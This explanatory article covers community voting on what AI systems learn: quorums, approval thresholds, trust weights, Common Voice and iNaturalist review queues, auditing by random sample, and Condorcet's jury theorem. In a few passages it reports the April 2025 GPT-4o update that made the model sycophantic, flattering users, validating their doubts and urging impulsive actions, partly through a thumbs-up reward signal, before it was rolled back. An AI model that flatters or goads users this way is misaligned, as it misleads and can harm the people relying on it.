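# Community voting on what an AI system learns: quorums, thresholds and how well crowds judge

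## What a community vote decides in the making of an AI system

Community voting on AI lets a group of people, not only the developer, decide by vote what goes into an AI system or comes out of it. The voters may be volunteers on a website, users of a product, members of a cooperative or a sample of the public. An *item* is anything they vote on, such as a recording of a spoken sentence, a chatbot's answer, a piece of advice for software agents, a note on a social media post or a principle of conduct. Most of the methods are older than the AI systems they are applied to. Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites have let users judge contributions for two decades, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, is older still.

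Community voting on how an AI system is made remains uncommon. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 projects that give affected people a documented say in an AI system. People took part most often in framing the problem, evaluation and governance, and less often in developing or training the model.

### Where a vote can act

An AI model consists largely of a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, find decisions fit for collective input at every stage of development, from whether to build a system to which sources it consults after release. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, see fewer suitable decisions. They regard low-level architecture as a technical matter ill-suited to community control, and the text used in a large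 model's initial training as too extensive for meaningful input. That leaves five points where a community can vote on separate items.

The most familiar thing for a community to vote on is the training example. A speech recogniser learns from recordings and their transcripts, an image classifier from photographs and their labels, and volunteers can check each pair before it enters the dataset. Volunteers do this for Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech, and on iNaturalist, where people identify one another's photographs of wildlife. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that most people hold preferences about individual data points, and suggest that they vote on the mix of sources or on kinds of data to exclude. Each approach seems right for different material. A volunteer can hear whether a recording matches its sentence, but nobody can read a whole web-scale dataset, so the only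 practical vote there is on its composition.

People can also vote by rating a model's responses. Preference training adjusts the model to produce more of what people rated well and less of what they rated badly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers give the model a prompt, collect its responses, score them on several reward signals, and update the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. A single rating shifts a score rather than approving anything by itself. The score shifts the weights slightly, and that change also affects answers that nobody rated.

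Some systems use a store of knowledge outside the model. When a user asks something, a program looks up relevant entries and adds them to the model's input, leaving the model's weights unchanged. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. A community can vote on the entries, as in cq, a shared store of advice for coding agents, but it has to vote beforehand because a vote would take too long while a user waits for a reply.

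Written principles affect more of a model's answers than any single entry does. Several developers train models to follow a list of them, often called a constitution, and one sentence on that list can affect answers on every subject. Finally, a vote can hold back finished outputs. In Community Notes, contributors write and rate notes on X posts. AI programs may also draft notes, but X shows a note to all users only after contributors' ratings have given it helpful status. This kind of vote decides what is published and doesn't change the model unless the developer also trains on the ratings.

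### One item from proposal to effect

Suppose a town offers its residents an AI assistant for questions about local services and lets them propose entries for its knowledge store. A resident submits the entry "The number 14 bus does not stop at the hospital on Sundays." It joins the *review queue*, the list of proposed items waiting for votes before they can take effect.

The town has set a *quorum* of five votes, the minimum participation required for a decision to count. Its *approval threshold*, the share, margin or score an item must reach once it has a quorum, is 75 percent in favour. After two days, three residents have voted, all for the entry. Approval is 100 percent, but the assistant can't use the entry yet because it is two votes short of the quorum. Two more votes come in, one for and one against. The entry now has its quorum, and four out of five votes is 80 percent approval,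 so the assistant begins to use it.

Suppose the town now adds *trust weights*, which make some people's votes count more than others', usually based on their track record. The resident who voted against has a long record of sound votes and gets a weight of 2. Two of those in favour are newcomers with a weight of 0.5 each, and the other two have a weight of 1 each. The same five votes now add up to 3 for and 2 against, so approval is 60 percent and the entry fails.

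Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, specifies a process of this kind for a knowledge base in which AI agents write the entries and cast the votes; he has tested it with simulated agents only. Each reviewer votes +1, 0 or −1, and the system multiplies every vote by its voter's weight and adds up the results:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

An entry becomes active if V reaches the acceptance threshold and enough reviewers have taken part. If V is at or below a lower threshold, the system retracts the entry, and anything in between goes to an arbiter. For the bus entry, V would be 3 without weights and 1 with them. Because V is a total rather than a share, three votes to none gives 3, and so does 53 to 50. Many of Johnson's entries would never come to a vote, because an entry that draws no objection within a few hours becomes active by default.

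The entry's effect is easy to follow once the town's assistant has it. If a resident asks on Saturday how to get to the hospital the next day, the program retrieves the entry and the model suggests another bus. If the operator later changes the timetable, someone can dispute the entry. Johnson would send it to new reviewers and require a higher quorum than in the original vote. If they retract it, the model's next answer will not use it.

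If the town instead uses approved entries as training examples, the bus entry and thousands of others change the weights together, and no single number in the model corresponds to the bus. Deleting the entry from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. The town would have to retrain from an earlier version, or train further on corrections and then test whether the old answer still comes up. In *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap at the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative of artists. Its members can withdraw work from the shared archive but have no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model trained on it.

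Finding out what effect a vote had can be hard. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) reviews an urban design project in which community workshops helped supply prompts and labels for a generative model. The organisers documented how they used the labels in training and evaluation, but provided no auditable record linking particular pieces of feedback to particular changes in the model's behaviour.

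Undoing a change to the weights can mean replacing the whole model, as OpenAI did in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, had made it noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It then restored the previous version of the model, which took about a day and also removed the update's other changes.

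### False approval and false rejection

A vote on a factual item can produce two kinds of error. A *false approval* lets a bad item through, and a *false rejection* keeps a good item out or leaves it undecided. Suppose an item says that the bus does not stop at the hospital on Sundays. If the bus does stop and the item is approved, a resident who relies on the assistant may pay for a taxi unnecessarily. If the bus does not stop and the item is still in the queue, someone may wait an hour at the hospital for a bus.

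A designer who sets the approval threshold has to trade admitting false entries against rejecting true ones. Suppose five people vote on each of 1,000 proposed entries, of which 800 are true and 200 false. Let *voter accuracy*, the probability that one voter judges an item correctly, be 80 percent, and let the voters judge independently. If three approvals are enough, the vote admits about 754 true entries and 12 false ones, and rejects about 46 true ones. If all five voters must approve, the vote admits almost no false entries but rejects about 538 true ones, two thirds of the total. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the designer needs more votes on each item or more accurate voters.

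How strict a vote should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does at the stage where the vote applies. A false entry in a knowledge store can reach everyone who asks about its subject, but an editor can delete it quickly. One bad recording among a million training examples does little harm, but if voters repeatedly approve the same mistake, the model learns it as a pattern, and deleting the examples after training does not correct the model. If voters wrongly reject a corrective note on social media, the misleading post stays uncorrected while people are still reading it.

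### Fact, taste and values

All of this arithmetic assumes that items are good or bad whatever the voters think. That is true of the bus entry, which anyone can check by going to the hospital on a Sunday. With such a check, it is possible to count the vote's false approvals or measure one resident's accuracy. Bachmann and colleagues connect this setting with epistemic voting, in which designers assume that a true answer exists and choose the rule most likely to recover it, given the way voters err. The check has to come from outside the vote, because five residents with the same outdated timetable could all agree and still be wrong.

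No later discovery can prove a vote on taste wrong, so "false approval" has no meaning here. If 60 percent of voters prefer a chatty answer and 40 percent a terse one, the split is information about the voters. A designer can pick the majority's favourite or give different people different styles. A designer can also use *soft labels*, described by Bachmann and colleagues, which record the spread of opinion instead of a single winner and have improved models' predictions in several settings.

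Questions of value, such as whether an assistant should refuse a risky medical question, also lack an answer key, but they are harder to split up because one rule usually applies to everybody, including those who voted against it. The losing side also has reasons as well as preferences, and Bachmann and colleagues object that existing alignment methods often treat such disagreement as noise. A critic can still assess the procedure by asking who took part, how much they knew about the issue, and whether a minority had influence in proportion to its size.

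Real items often mix the three. Johnson's reviewers must give a reason for each vote, but votes for reasons as different as "inaccurate", "redundant" and "harmful" all count toward the same total. A similar problem arose with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision. The users' reaction was decent evidence about taste, but not about whether the answers were true or good for the person reading them.

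### Advisory and binding votes

A community vote can be advisory, informing a decision that somebody else makes, or binding, settling the decision itself. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes a scale from level 0, where a developer decides alone, to level 5, where a public process also controls when and how votes take place. At level 1 the result is advice. At level 2 it takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it under criteria that were public or at least settled beforehand. From level 3 the developer cannot veto a result that is feasible and within the vote's remit.

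In 2012 Facebook held a seven-day vote on changes to its terms and data policy. The result would be binding if more than 30 percent of users took part, and advisory otherwise. Schrage (2012), writing for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote*, reported that 668,872 people voted and 589,141 of them, or 88 percent, recommended keeping the existing documents. Facebook had more than a billion users, so the quorum was above 300 million, roughly 450 times the turnout. The vote was therefore only advisory, and the company adopted the changes.

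A promise to follow the result of a vote is also easier to check at some stages of making an AI system than at others. Communities that govern themselves on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, can have software carry out the result automatically. Allen and colleagues find that this isn't possible for AI models that developers train on their own machines, because methods for proving how someone trained a model lag far behind what the most advanced models would require. By contrast, any voter can open a public knowledge store and see whether an entry the community voted on is there. Allen and colleagues also find that AI companies have explored community votes on model behaviour without meaningfully adopting them.

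### Explicit votes and reused votes

In an explicit vote, the voter knows which item the vote decides, but much of the voting that has shaped AI models was not explicit. To train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, Radford, Wu and colleagues (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*) wanted web pages that people had filtered. Checking pages by hand would have cost too much, so they collected the outbound links on Reddit, a discussion site, that had received at least 3 karma, the site's score from user votes. This produced 45 million links and, after cleaning, slightly more than 8 million documents.

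Radford and colleagues built GPT-2's training dataset from web pages linked on Reddit, keeping only links with a score of at least three points. This is an approval threshold with no separate quorum. They took the score as a rough sign that other users had found a link interesting, educational or just funny, and a page can be any of these without being accurate. Reddit's users had voted on the links for the forum, before the dataset existed. Reused votes like these are plentiful and easy to collect, and voters who don't expect a model to learn from their votes have no reason to vote in order to steer it. That protection weakens once people find out that their votes are also used for training.

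## Review queues in use and the accuracy of what they approve

Mozilla opened Common Voice to English speakers in July 2017 and to speakers of other languages in June 2018. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and other volunteers vote on the recordings. Mozilla publishes the vote counts with the audio, so outsiders can check the recordings that voters approved.

### Common Voice: two matching votes

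A listener on Common Voice hears a recording, sees the sentence the speaker was supposed to read, and marks the pair as correct or incorrect. Under the original rule, described in *Common Voice* (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019), two yes votes approve a recording and two no votes reject it, so a third person listens only when the first two disagree. According to a reply in the project's forum thread *How clips validation works?*, the rule comes from research on crowdsourcing.

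Reviewers also vote on the sentences before anyone records them, and two out of three must accept a sentence that a volunteer submits. For languages with more than 500,000 Wikipedia articles, a program also extracts sentences from Wikipedia under rules that the language's community supplies. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) gives Wikipedia as the source of 93 percent of its English sentences. Much of the community's influence over the English text therefore comes from the extraction rules.

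Later descriptions of the vote on recordings differ on contested cases. In Mozilla's documentation, as copied in July 2025 at the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, a recording is approved once it has at least two votes and more yes than no. It is rejected if it has at least two votes and more no than yes, or at least three votes and a tie. *Automatic Validation of the Non-Validated Spanish Speech Data of Common Voice 17.0* (Hernández Mena, Scalvini and í Lág, 2025) describes a stricter rule, which requires at least two more yes votes than no votes for approval.

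| Yes and no votes | Original rule | Mozilla's documentation | Two more yes than no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Third listener decides | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2 and 0 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| 2 and 1 | Approved | Approved | Undecided |
| 2 and 2 | Cannot arise | Rejected | Undecided |
| 3 and 2 | Cannot arise | Approved | Undecided |

The original rule and Mozilla's documentation agree on every recording that had three or fewer listeners. They differ only on recordings with surplus votes, which Ardila and colleagues say some recordings received because of early software faults. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) also gives the rule as two yes votes to approve and two no votes to reject, so "two matching votes" still seems the right short description. Anyone who reuses the data should apply the rule to the published counts and compare the result with Mozilla's own sorting. Recordings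 with two votes for and one against matter most, because the stricter rule would remove them from the approved set.

Approved recordings go into the official training, development and test sets, which developers use to train speech recognisers, tune them and measure their errors. A wrongly approved recording in the training set is one bad example among many, but in the test set it can cause a recogniser's correct transcription to be counted as an error, because the official transcript doesn't match what the speaker said.

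Mozilla also releases the rejected and undecided recordings, and removes a recording only when its contributor asks. The vote therefore determines what goes into the official sets, but developers can make their own selections. They can keep only recordings with two yes votes and no dissent if they want cleaner data, or look for good recordings among the undecided if they want more.

In the English release of March 2026, volunteers had approved 1,881,067 of 2,574,404 recordings (73.1 percent) and rejected 310,527 (12.1 percent), with the rest undecided. The approval rate among decided recordings was about 86 percent. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports 687,158 approved and 41,244 rejected Pashto recordings for December 2025, a 94 percent approval rate among decided recordings, although about 1.57 million others were still undecided. The higher rate could mean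 that Pashto speakers made cleaner recordings or that Pashto reviewers were more lenient. Approval rates can't show how accurate the votes are because they are calculated from those same votes.

### What the listeners are asked to judge

Mozilla Common Voice tells reviewers that it is usually best to approve a recording they can hear and understand. It tells them to reject a recording with a lot of background noise, other people talking, or pronunciation that makes it impossible to understand, but not to reject one because the speaker's accent differs from their own.

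The instruction about accents affects which speakers the finished recogniser works for. If reviewers rejected unfamiliar accents, most false rejections would affect certain groups of speakers, and the training data would contain less of their speech. The vote's overall error rate might still look low. To detect this, a designer has to compare rejection rates between accents and then listen to a sample of the rejected recordings from each.

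Review guidance that covers noise and pronunciation can still miss other problems, such as synthetic voices. Libra, in *Low Quality Russian Script Speech dataset. Synthesized voices*, reported that about 40 to 50 percent of the 100 to 200 Russian recordings they had checked were computer-generated voices reading the sentences. This was one volunteer's rough count on the review page, so it doesn't measure how many synthetic voices were approved. Reviewers are advised to approve whatever is audible and understandable, and a synthetic voice that reads the sentence clearly meets that standard. The project replied on the forum that such voices are unwelcome and that reviewers should vote no, but a reviewer who has never seen the forum has no particular reason to do so.

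A similar problem came up in the English part of Spontaneous Speech, a companion collection of unscripted talk. The forum post *SpS. Questions and Problems in English Dataset* describes many recordings in other languages and a lack of clear instructions for handling them. Some volunteers reported these recordings, while others handled them differently. Raising the number of votes would do little to fix this because the volunteers disagree about the rule, not about what they heard. Adding a sentence to the guidelines would probably help more.

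### Errors that extra votes would not catch

Lau, Chen and colleagues at Google (2025) audited version 17 of Common Voice and two other speech datasets in *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*. They asked native speakers of around 40 languages to review 100 randomly chosen sentences, with their audio, from each language's part of each dataset. The reviewers considered whether the text made sense, whether the audio matched it, and which language and dialect it was in. The team also used automatic tools to measure properties such as the length of each recording and the share of it that was speech. Apart from the figures on speakers, the analysis covered only recordings that the volunteers had approved.

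Some faulty recordings are approved because one listener misses a skipped word or audio that stops early. More votes reduce these false approvals, since another listener may notice the fault. But more votes would not have helped with the most serious faults in the audit, because every careful listener would have voted the same way.

Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, which spell many common words differently. Common Voice labels its Norwegian collection as Nynorsk. When Lau and colleagues classified its 1,174 approved sentences with a script, 65 percent were Nynorsk, 8 percent were Bokmål, 14 percent mixed the two, and the rest had no distinguishing words. A volunteer who hears a Bokmål sentence read correctly will approve the recording, and so would ten more volunteers, because they are asked whether the recording matches its text, not whether the text is in the right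 standard.

To see how much the spelling standard matters, the team measured the word error rate of a recogniser trained on Bokmål. This rate counts missing, added and substituted words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. It was 49.1 percent on Common Voice's Norwegian recordings and 23.8 percent on FLEURS, a dataset whose Norwegian is mostly Bokmål. Substituted words accounted for nearly all of the difference, and on inspection most of them were legitimate Bokmål spellings. The comparison shows what happens when a developer tests a model against the other spelling standard, but it doesn't measure the harm done by the 8 percent of stray sentences. The two datasets also differ in other ways.

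The Taiwanese Southern Min data has such a fault, which contributors introduced for a good reason. Most speakers are not proficient in reading or writing the language, and those who are use Chinese characters, Latin letters or a mixture. Contributors told Lau and colleagues that they had put both scripts into each prompt so that as many people as possible could take part. Speakers then read each word or phrase once, although the text contained it twice, so the recordings do not literally match their transcripts. A sensible volunteer who understood the arrangement would still approve them, and a speech recogniser trained on them would learn to write everything twice. Lau and colleagues judge this part of the dataset nearly unusable without heavy cleaning.

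The label itself can also be ambiguous. In Hong Kong people speak Cantonese but do much of their formal writing in Standard Written Chinese, which is based largely on Mandarin. Of the 92,620 sentences in the collection labelled Chinese (Hong Kong), about 40 percent were recognisably Cantonese, 10 percent were Standard Written Chinese, and half had no marker of either. Contributors had interpreted the label differently, and each could approve recordings in good faith.

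In all of these cases, the project needs to make a decision before the queue opens. Listeners can't work out which spelling of Norwegian is right for the dataset, because that depends on what the dataset is for. Lau and colleagues recommend that linguists and native speakers settle the script, dialect and level of formality together at the start, and that the project then give contributors detailed instructions. A community could vote on these choices, but it would be voting on a policy. In a smaller example, common keyboards lack eight Pashto letters, which people often drop or replace when they type. *Pashto Common Voice* warns that prompts typed this way will lead speakers to mispronounce words, so reviewers should catch the error when they vote on sentences, where correcting one prompt prevents a series of bad recordings.

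Other faults are invisible to anyone who judges one item at a time. The Catalan collection contains a long run of sentences that say "I have never been to" followed by a different town. Each is good Catalan, so a volunteer who sees five in a session may find nothing wrong. Lau and colleagues found at least hundreds of such template sentences in each of four collections. Very short recordings raise the same difficulty. In 35 languages the median recording lasted under four seconds, and earlier research has found that recognisers can fail on speech much longer than anything in their training data. In four languages, less than half of the audio was speech, partly because people started recording well before saying a one-word prompt and stopped well after.

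A designer can deal with these problems without a vote on each item. Software can reject a silent file or count how often a sentence pattern recurs, and the community can vote on limits, such as how many sentences may follow one template or how many hours one speaker may contribute. A limit on hours per speaker would have mattered for Macedonian, where 19 people had supplied almost 23 hours. Bachmann and colleagues favour this kind of vote on the composition of a dataset.

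### Checking the queue with a speech recogniser

When volunteers are slow to vote, speech recognition software can check some of the recordings. In the Spanish collection, volunteers had approved only about a quarter of 2,220 hours. Hernández Mena and colleagues ran only the undecided recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and accepted those whose transcript matched the prompt exactly, ignoring case and punctuation. They accepted 581,680 of the 1,138,631 recordings Whisper transcribed, or 51 percent, for a total of 784 hours.

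A single wrong letter in Whisper's transcript was enough to exclude a recording, so some of the other 49 percent were excluded for Whisper's mistakes rather than the speakers'. The result doesn't measure how often the human vote was right, because that vote had not approved any of these recordings. It does show that undecided status is a poor guide to quality, since at least half of the recordings that volunteers had left undecided were probably fine.

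The team tested quality indirectly by training the same recogniser on different sets and measuring its word error rate on the official Spanish test set.

| Training recordings | Approximate hours | Word error rate on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by volunteers | 500 | 5.13% |
| Accepted by Whisper | 784 | 5.23% |
| Both sets together | 1,284 | 3.93% |

The recordings that Whisper accepted were clearly usable, but perhaps less useful per hour, because training on 784 hours of them did no better than training on 500 hours chosen by people. One reason could be that exact matching favours easy recordings. A recogniser will most often fail on the accents and conditions that were rarest in its training data, and a new model would learn most from those recordings. The improvement from combining the sets is harder to interpret, because the team also used 32 processors for that run and 12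 for each of the others, over the same 48 hours. All three models were also tested on recordings that volunteers had approved, so the test would contain any fault that volunteers systematically let through.

A cautious designer could use a speech recogniser to order the review queue instead of clearing it automatically. Recordings that match their text exactly could be approved with one human vote. Those that don't could go to reviewers first, with a reminder that an unfamiliar accent may be the cause. People would then still judge recordings from the speakers the recogniser transcribes least accurately.

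### iNaturalist: agreement on a label

On iNaturalist, people upload photographs of wild plants and animals and suggest which species each one shows. They choose among many possible labels, whereas Common Voice listeners answer yes or no. A record reaches "research grade" when it has at least two identifications and more than two thirds of the identifiers agree on the species. It must also include basic evidence such as a date and a place.

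iNaturalist requires more than two thirds agreement, so it is stricter than Common Voice, where a two-to-one vote most often settles a disputed recording. If two people call a bird a willow warbler and a third calls it a chiffchaff, the record stays undecided. A third vote for willow warbler raises agreement to 75 percent, and the record passes. iNaturalist is more lenient in that the person who took the photograph usually supplies one of the identifications, so only one other person needs to agree. On Common Voice the speaker has no vote. One contributor to the forum thread wondered whether speakers who had played back their own recordings might count as one vote, but called it a bad idea if only one more vote would then be needed.

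iNaturalist doesn't require photographs to be research grade, its standard for scientific records, before using them to train the vision model that suggests species. The training photographs also include captive animals and cultivated plants, which can't reach research grade because the site reserves it for wild organisms. Accuracy figures for research-grade records therefore don't directly measure the accuracy of the training data, although the two sets overlap heavily.

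The model also influences the vote. When a user uploads a photograph, the site offers the model's suggestions, and accepting one counts as a vote for it. If a second user accepts the same suggestion without looking closely, the record can reach research grade on the basis of a single model prediction. Two votes that share a source of error are weaker evidence than two independent votes, and readers can't tell from the vote count which kind they have.

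iNaturalist has audited itself by drawing random samples of its records and asking people with experience of the species concerned to identify them again. It began with samples of 1,000 and later used 10,000. Depending on the round, about 95 to 97 percent of research-grade records were correct. In one round the figure for records that still needed identifications was 79 percent.

Voting accounts for only part of the gap between 79 percent and the mid-nineties. Records often stay undecided because the photograph is blurred or the species is hard to tell from its relatives, so they would be less accurate under any rule. The 79 percent also measures false rejection, because about 790 of every 1,000 undecided records already had the right name, and a scientist who used only research-grade records would lose them.

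### How to audit a queue by random sample

Most review queues could copy iNaturalist's method. The auditor draws items at random from the approved pile, has someone more reliable than the voters judge each one again, and takes the share that turn out to be bad as an estimate of the false approvals in the whole pile. If the share of bad items in a sample of *n* is *p*, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about

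1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an error rate of 4 percent, a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 about 0.4. The size of the full collection hardly matters, so 1,000 items are as informative about two million recordings as about fifty thousand. Small samples can still reveal serious faults. Reading 100 Taiwanese Southern Min prompts, the number per language in the Google audit, is enough to notice that they repeat each word in a second script. But a sample of 100 is too small to compare two review rules. If five items were bad, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent, and if none were, it could still be as high as 3 percent.

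The auditor needs a separate sample of rejected items, which designers easily forget because rejected items cause no complaints. Suppose an auditor listened to 1,000 of the 310,527 English recordings that Common Voice volunteers rejected and found that 200 were good. That would suggest the volunteers had wrongly rejected about 62,000 recordings, give or take 8,000. If most of those came from speakers with a few particular accents, the project's organizers would know which part of the guidance to rewrite.

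Accuracy estimates from expert audits assume that the experts are right. When few items are bad, even a small rate of expert error distorts the result. If 96 percent of records are correct and an expert misidentifies 2 percent of them at random, the expert will confirm only about 94 percent, and the apparent error rate will rise from 4 to about 6 percent. If experts can see the existing label and tend to go along with it, the apparent error rate will be too low. Hiding the earlier votes removes that influence, and giving some items to two experts separately shows how often experts disagree.

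Even experts won be able to judge some items. An auditor might find 95 items in 100 correct, one wrong and four that nobody could settle from the photograph. "95 percent correct" and "1 percent incorrect" would both be accurate, but a reader who saw only one of them could form quite a different view of the queue, so an audit should report the percentages of correct, incorrect and unsettled items.

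An average accuracy rate can also hide errors in the items that matter most. A random sample of wildlife records consists mostly of common species, which many people can identify, so it provides little information about rare beetles. A random sample of speech likewise contains mostly common accents. To learn about a small group, the auditor has to sample it separately, then weight each group's results by its size when calculating the overall rate.

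### Chatbot answers and advice for agents

Open Assistant, a volunteer project that ran in 2023, used a review queue for chatbot training data. Volunteers wrote both the users' questions and the assistant's replies. Others checked each message for problems such as spam, and ranked alternative replies to the same question from best to worst. The organisers reported more than 13,000 volunteers and about 161,000 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers therefore voted both on which messages to admit and on which replies they preferred, and the rankings could be used for preference training.

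Open Assistant's volunteers were a narrow group. About nine in ten of those who answered the organisers' survey were men, and most of the messages were in English or Spanish. This might do little harm on factual questions if the volunteers knew the answers. But ranking replies is also a matter of taste, so a skewed group produces skewed rankings however carefully each member votes. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but any project that recruits its voters from online enthusiasts is likely to face the same skew.

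Mozilla.ai's cq, which appeared in 2026, applies review to advice that coding agents share. An agent that discovers, say, that a payment service returns a misleading error code can store the discovery for other agents. Each entry starts with a confidence score of 0.5, which rises when other agents confirm that the advice worked. Entries are designed to move from a store on one developer's machine to one shared by a team and then to a public one, but a person must approve each move, even if agents have confirmed the entry. At launch, cq had the local store, team sharing and a screen for human reviewers, but the public store was still planned.

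The system can use a starting score of 0.5 without anyone believing that half of all new entries are true. The scores can be read as probabilities only if someone draws a random sample of entries with a score of, say, 0.8 and finds that about 80 percent of them are right. Confirmations can also mislead, because ten agents that run on the same model may misread the same error message in the same way, much as two iNaturalist users may accept the same suggestion. An agent's task can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the advice. The human reviewer can catch such cases, but only by testing the advice and not merely approving entries with high scores.

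Votes reused from another site, such as the Reddit scores that filtered GPT-2's training text, are the hardest to audit. The voters weren't asked a specific question about the links, so an auditor sampling 1,000 of those links would first have to decide what to check them for.

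## How well crowds judge, and whether voters should confer first

An audit measures how accurate a review queue has been. A designer who wants to estimate a vote's accuracy before it opens can start from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions with a correct answer, so it applies to the bus entry but not to matters of taste.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

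The theorem has two premises. Each voter must be right more often than wrong, and voters must err independently, meaning that one person's mistake on an item doesn't make another person's mistake on it more likely. If both premises hold and everyone is equally accurate, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching certainty.

For an odd number of voters *n*, each with accuracy *p*, the probability that the majority is right is

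P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. If three voters are each right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time.

| Number of voters | Majority right, accuracy 0.45 | Majority right, accuracy 0.55 | Majority right, accuracy 0.6 |
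|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% | 68% |
| 11 | 37% | 63% | 75% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The majority vote of hundreds of people can be reliable even when each person is a weak judge, but review queues rarely get hundreds of votes per item. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, going from one voter to eleven raises the chance of a correct decision by only eight percentage points. Improving each voter's accuracy with clearer instructions can help more than adding voters. Five people who are each right 70 percent of the time reach the right majority about 84 percent of the time, as often as 23 people with an accuracy of 60 percent.

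If each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse, and every added voter makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A simple majority is not always the best rule, either. Mann (2023) notes in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision making* that it is optimal for anonymous, independent votes when both answers are equally likely beforehand and equally easy to recognise. In a queue where most proposals are good, the best approval threshold may not be a simple majority.

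### What correlated votes are worth

Real voters read the same websites, learned from the same teachers and hear the same bad recording, so their errors tend to coincide. A correlation *r* measures by how much, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for votes that are always right or wrong together. If every pair of voters has the same correlation, *n* votes are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten votes are worth 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7. A hundred votes are worth about 3.3, so the extra ninety add little more than half a vote. However many people take part, the total can never exceed 1/r.

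The formula comes from the variance of an average. If one vote has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. Correlation between the votes multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance as the average of the correlated votes.

A designer can estimate *r* by giving the same people a set of items with known answers. If *e* is their error rate and *b* is the share of items that two of them both get wrong, then

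r = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e))

If two voters each err on 20 percent of items and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on 4 percent of items. If they are instead both wrong on the same 10 percent of items, the correlation between their errors is (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80), or about 0.38. Ten voters whose errors are this correlated are worth about 2.3 independent ones.

The effective number of votes describes how much the vote share fluctuates, which differs from how often the majority is right. Suppose voters have an accuracy of 0.85 on the 90 percent of items that are ordinary, but only 0.35 on the 10 percent that are misleading. Their average accuracy is 0.8, and the correlation between votes across all items is 0.14. By the formula, 101 votes are equivalent to nearly seven independent ones, and seven independent voters with an accuracy of 0.8 would have a correct majority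 about 97 percent of the time. But the majority of these 101 voters is right only about 90 percent of the time, because it gets almost every misleading item wrong. Five voters would also be right about 90 percent of the time, so adding the other 96 doesn't improve overall accuracy.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) reviews versions of the theorem with more realistic premises than Condorcet's. His two premises, that people err independently and that each is more likely right than wrong, are hard to satisfy together. Considering a single item with its evidence makes the first more plausible but the second less so, because the evidence may mislead nearly everyone. The Norwegian recordings in Common Voice, with their two spelling standards, were an example of this problem.

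In a laboratory experiment by Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt, 63 percent of people answering alone wrongly picked Agamemnon over Menelaus as the husband of Helen of Troy. If each voter has a 37 percent chance of being right, a majority of 101 independent voters would be right about three times in a thousand. The appendix to their paper, *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd*, reports that in online trials, on questions most people got wrong, majorities of 100 people answering independently were right 9 percent of the time. More votes can't correct the result on questions like these, but clearer instructions, better evidence or different voters might.

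### Lay crowds against professional fact-checkers

Ordinary people judge some things more accurately than others, and news articles are among the harder cases researchers have tested. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had picked out for checking, many because they seemed likely to mislead. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person rated 20 articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, spending up to half an hour on each.

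All three professionals put an article in the same category, such as true or misleading, only 49 percent of the time, and their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. When laypeople could see who had published the article, the average score of eight of them, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66.

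The crowd came close to matching professional fact-checkers, at a cost of about 90 cents per article for ten ratings, but this result doesn't show that it was as good. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three professionals, while comparing the professionals with one another in pairs. An average contains less individual noise, so other ratings tend to correlate with it more strongly. If every pair of fact-checkers correlates at 0.62, another checker of the same quality should correlate with the average of three at about 0.72, which is above the crowd's 0.66.

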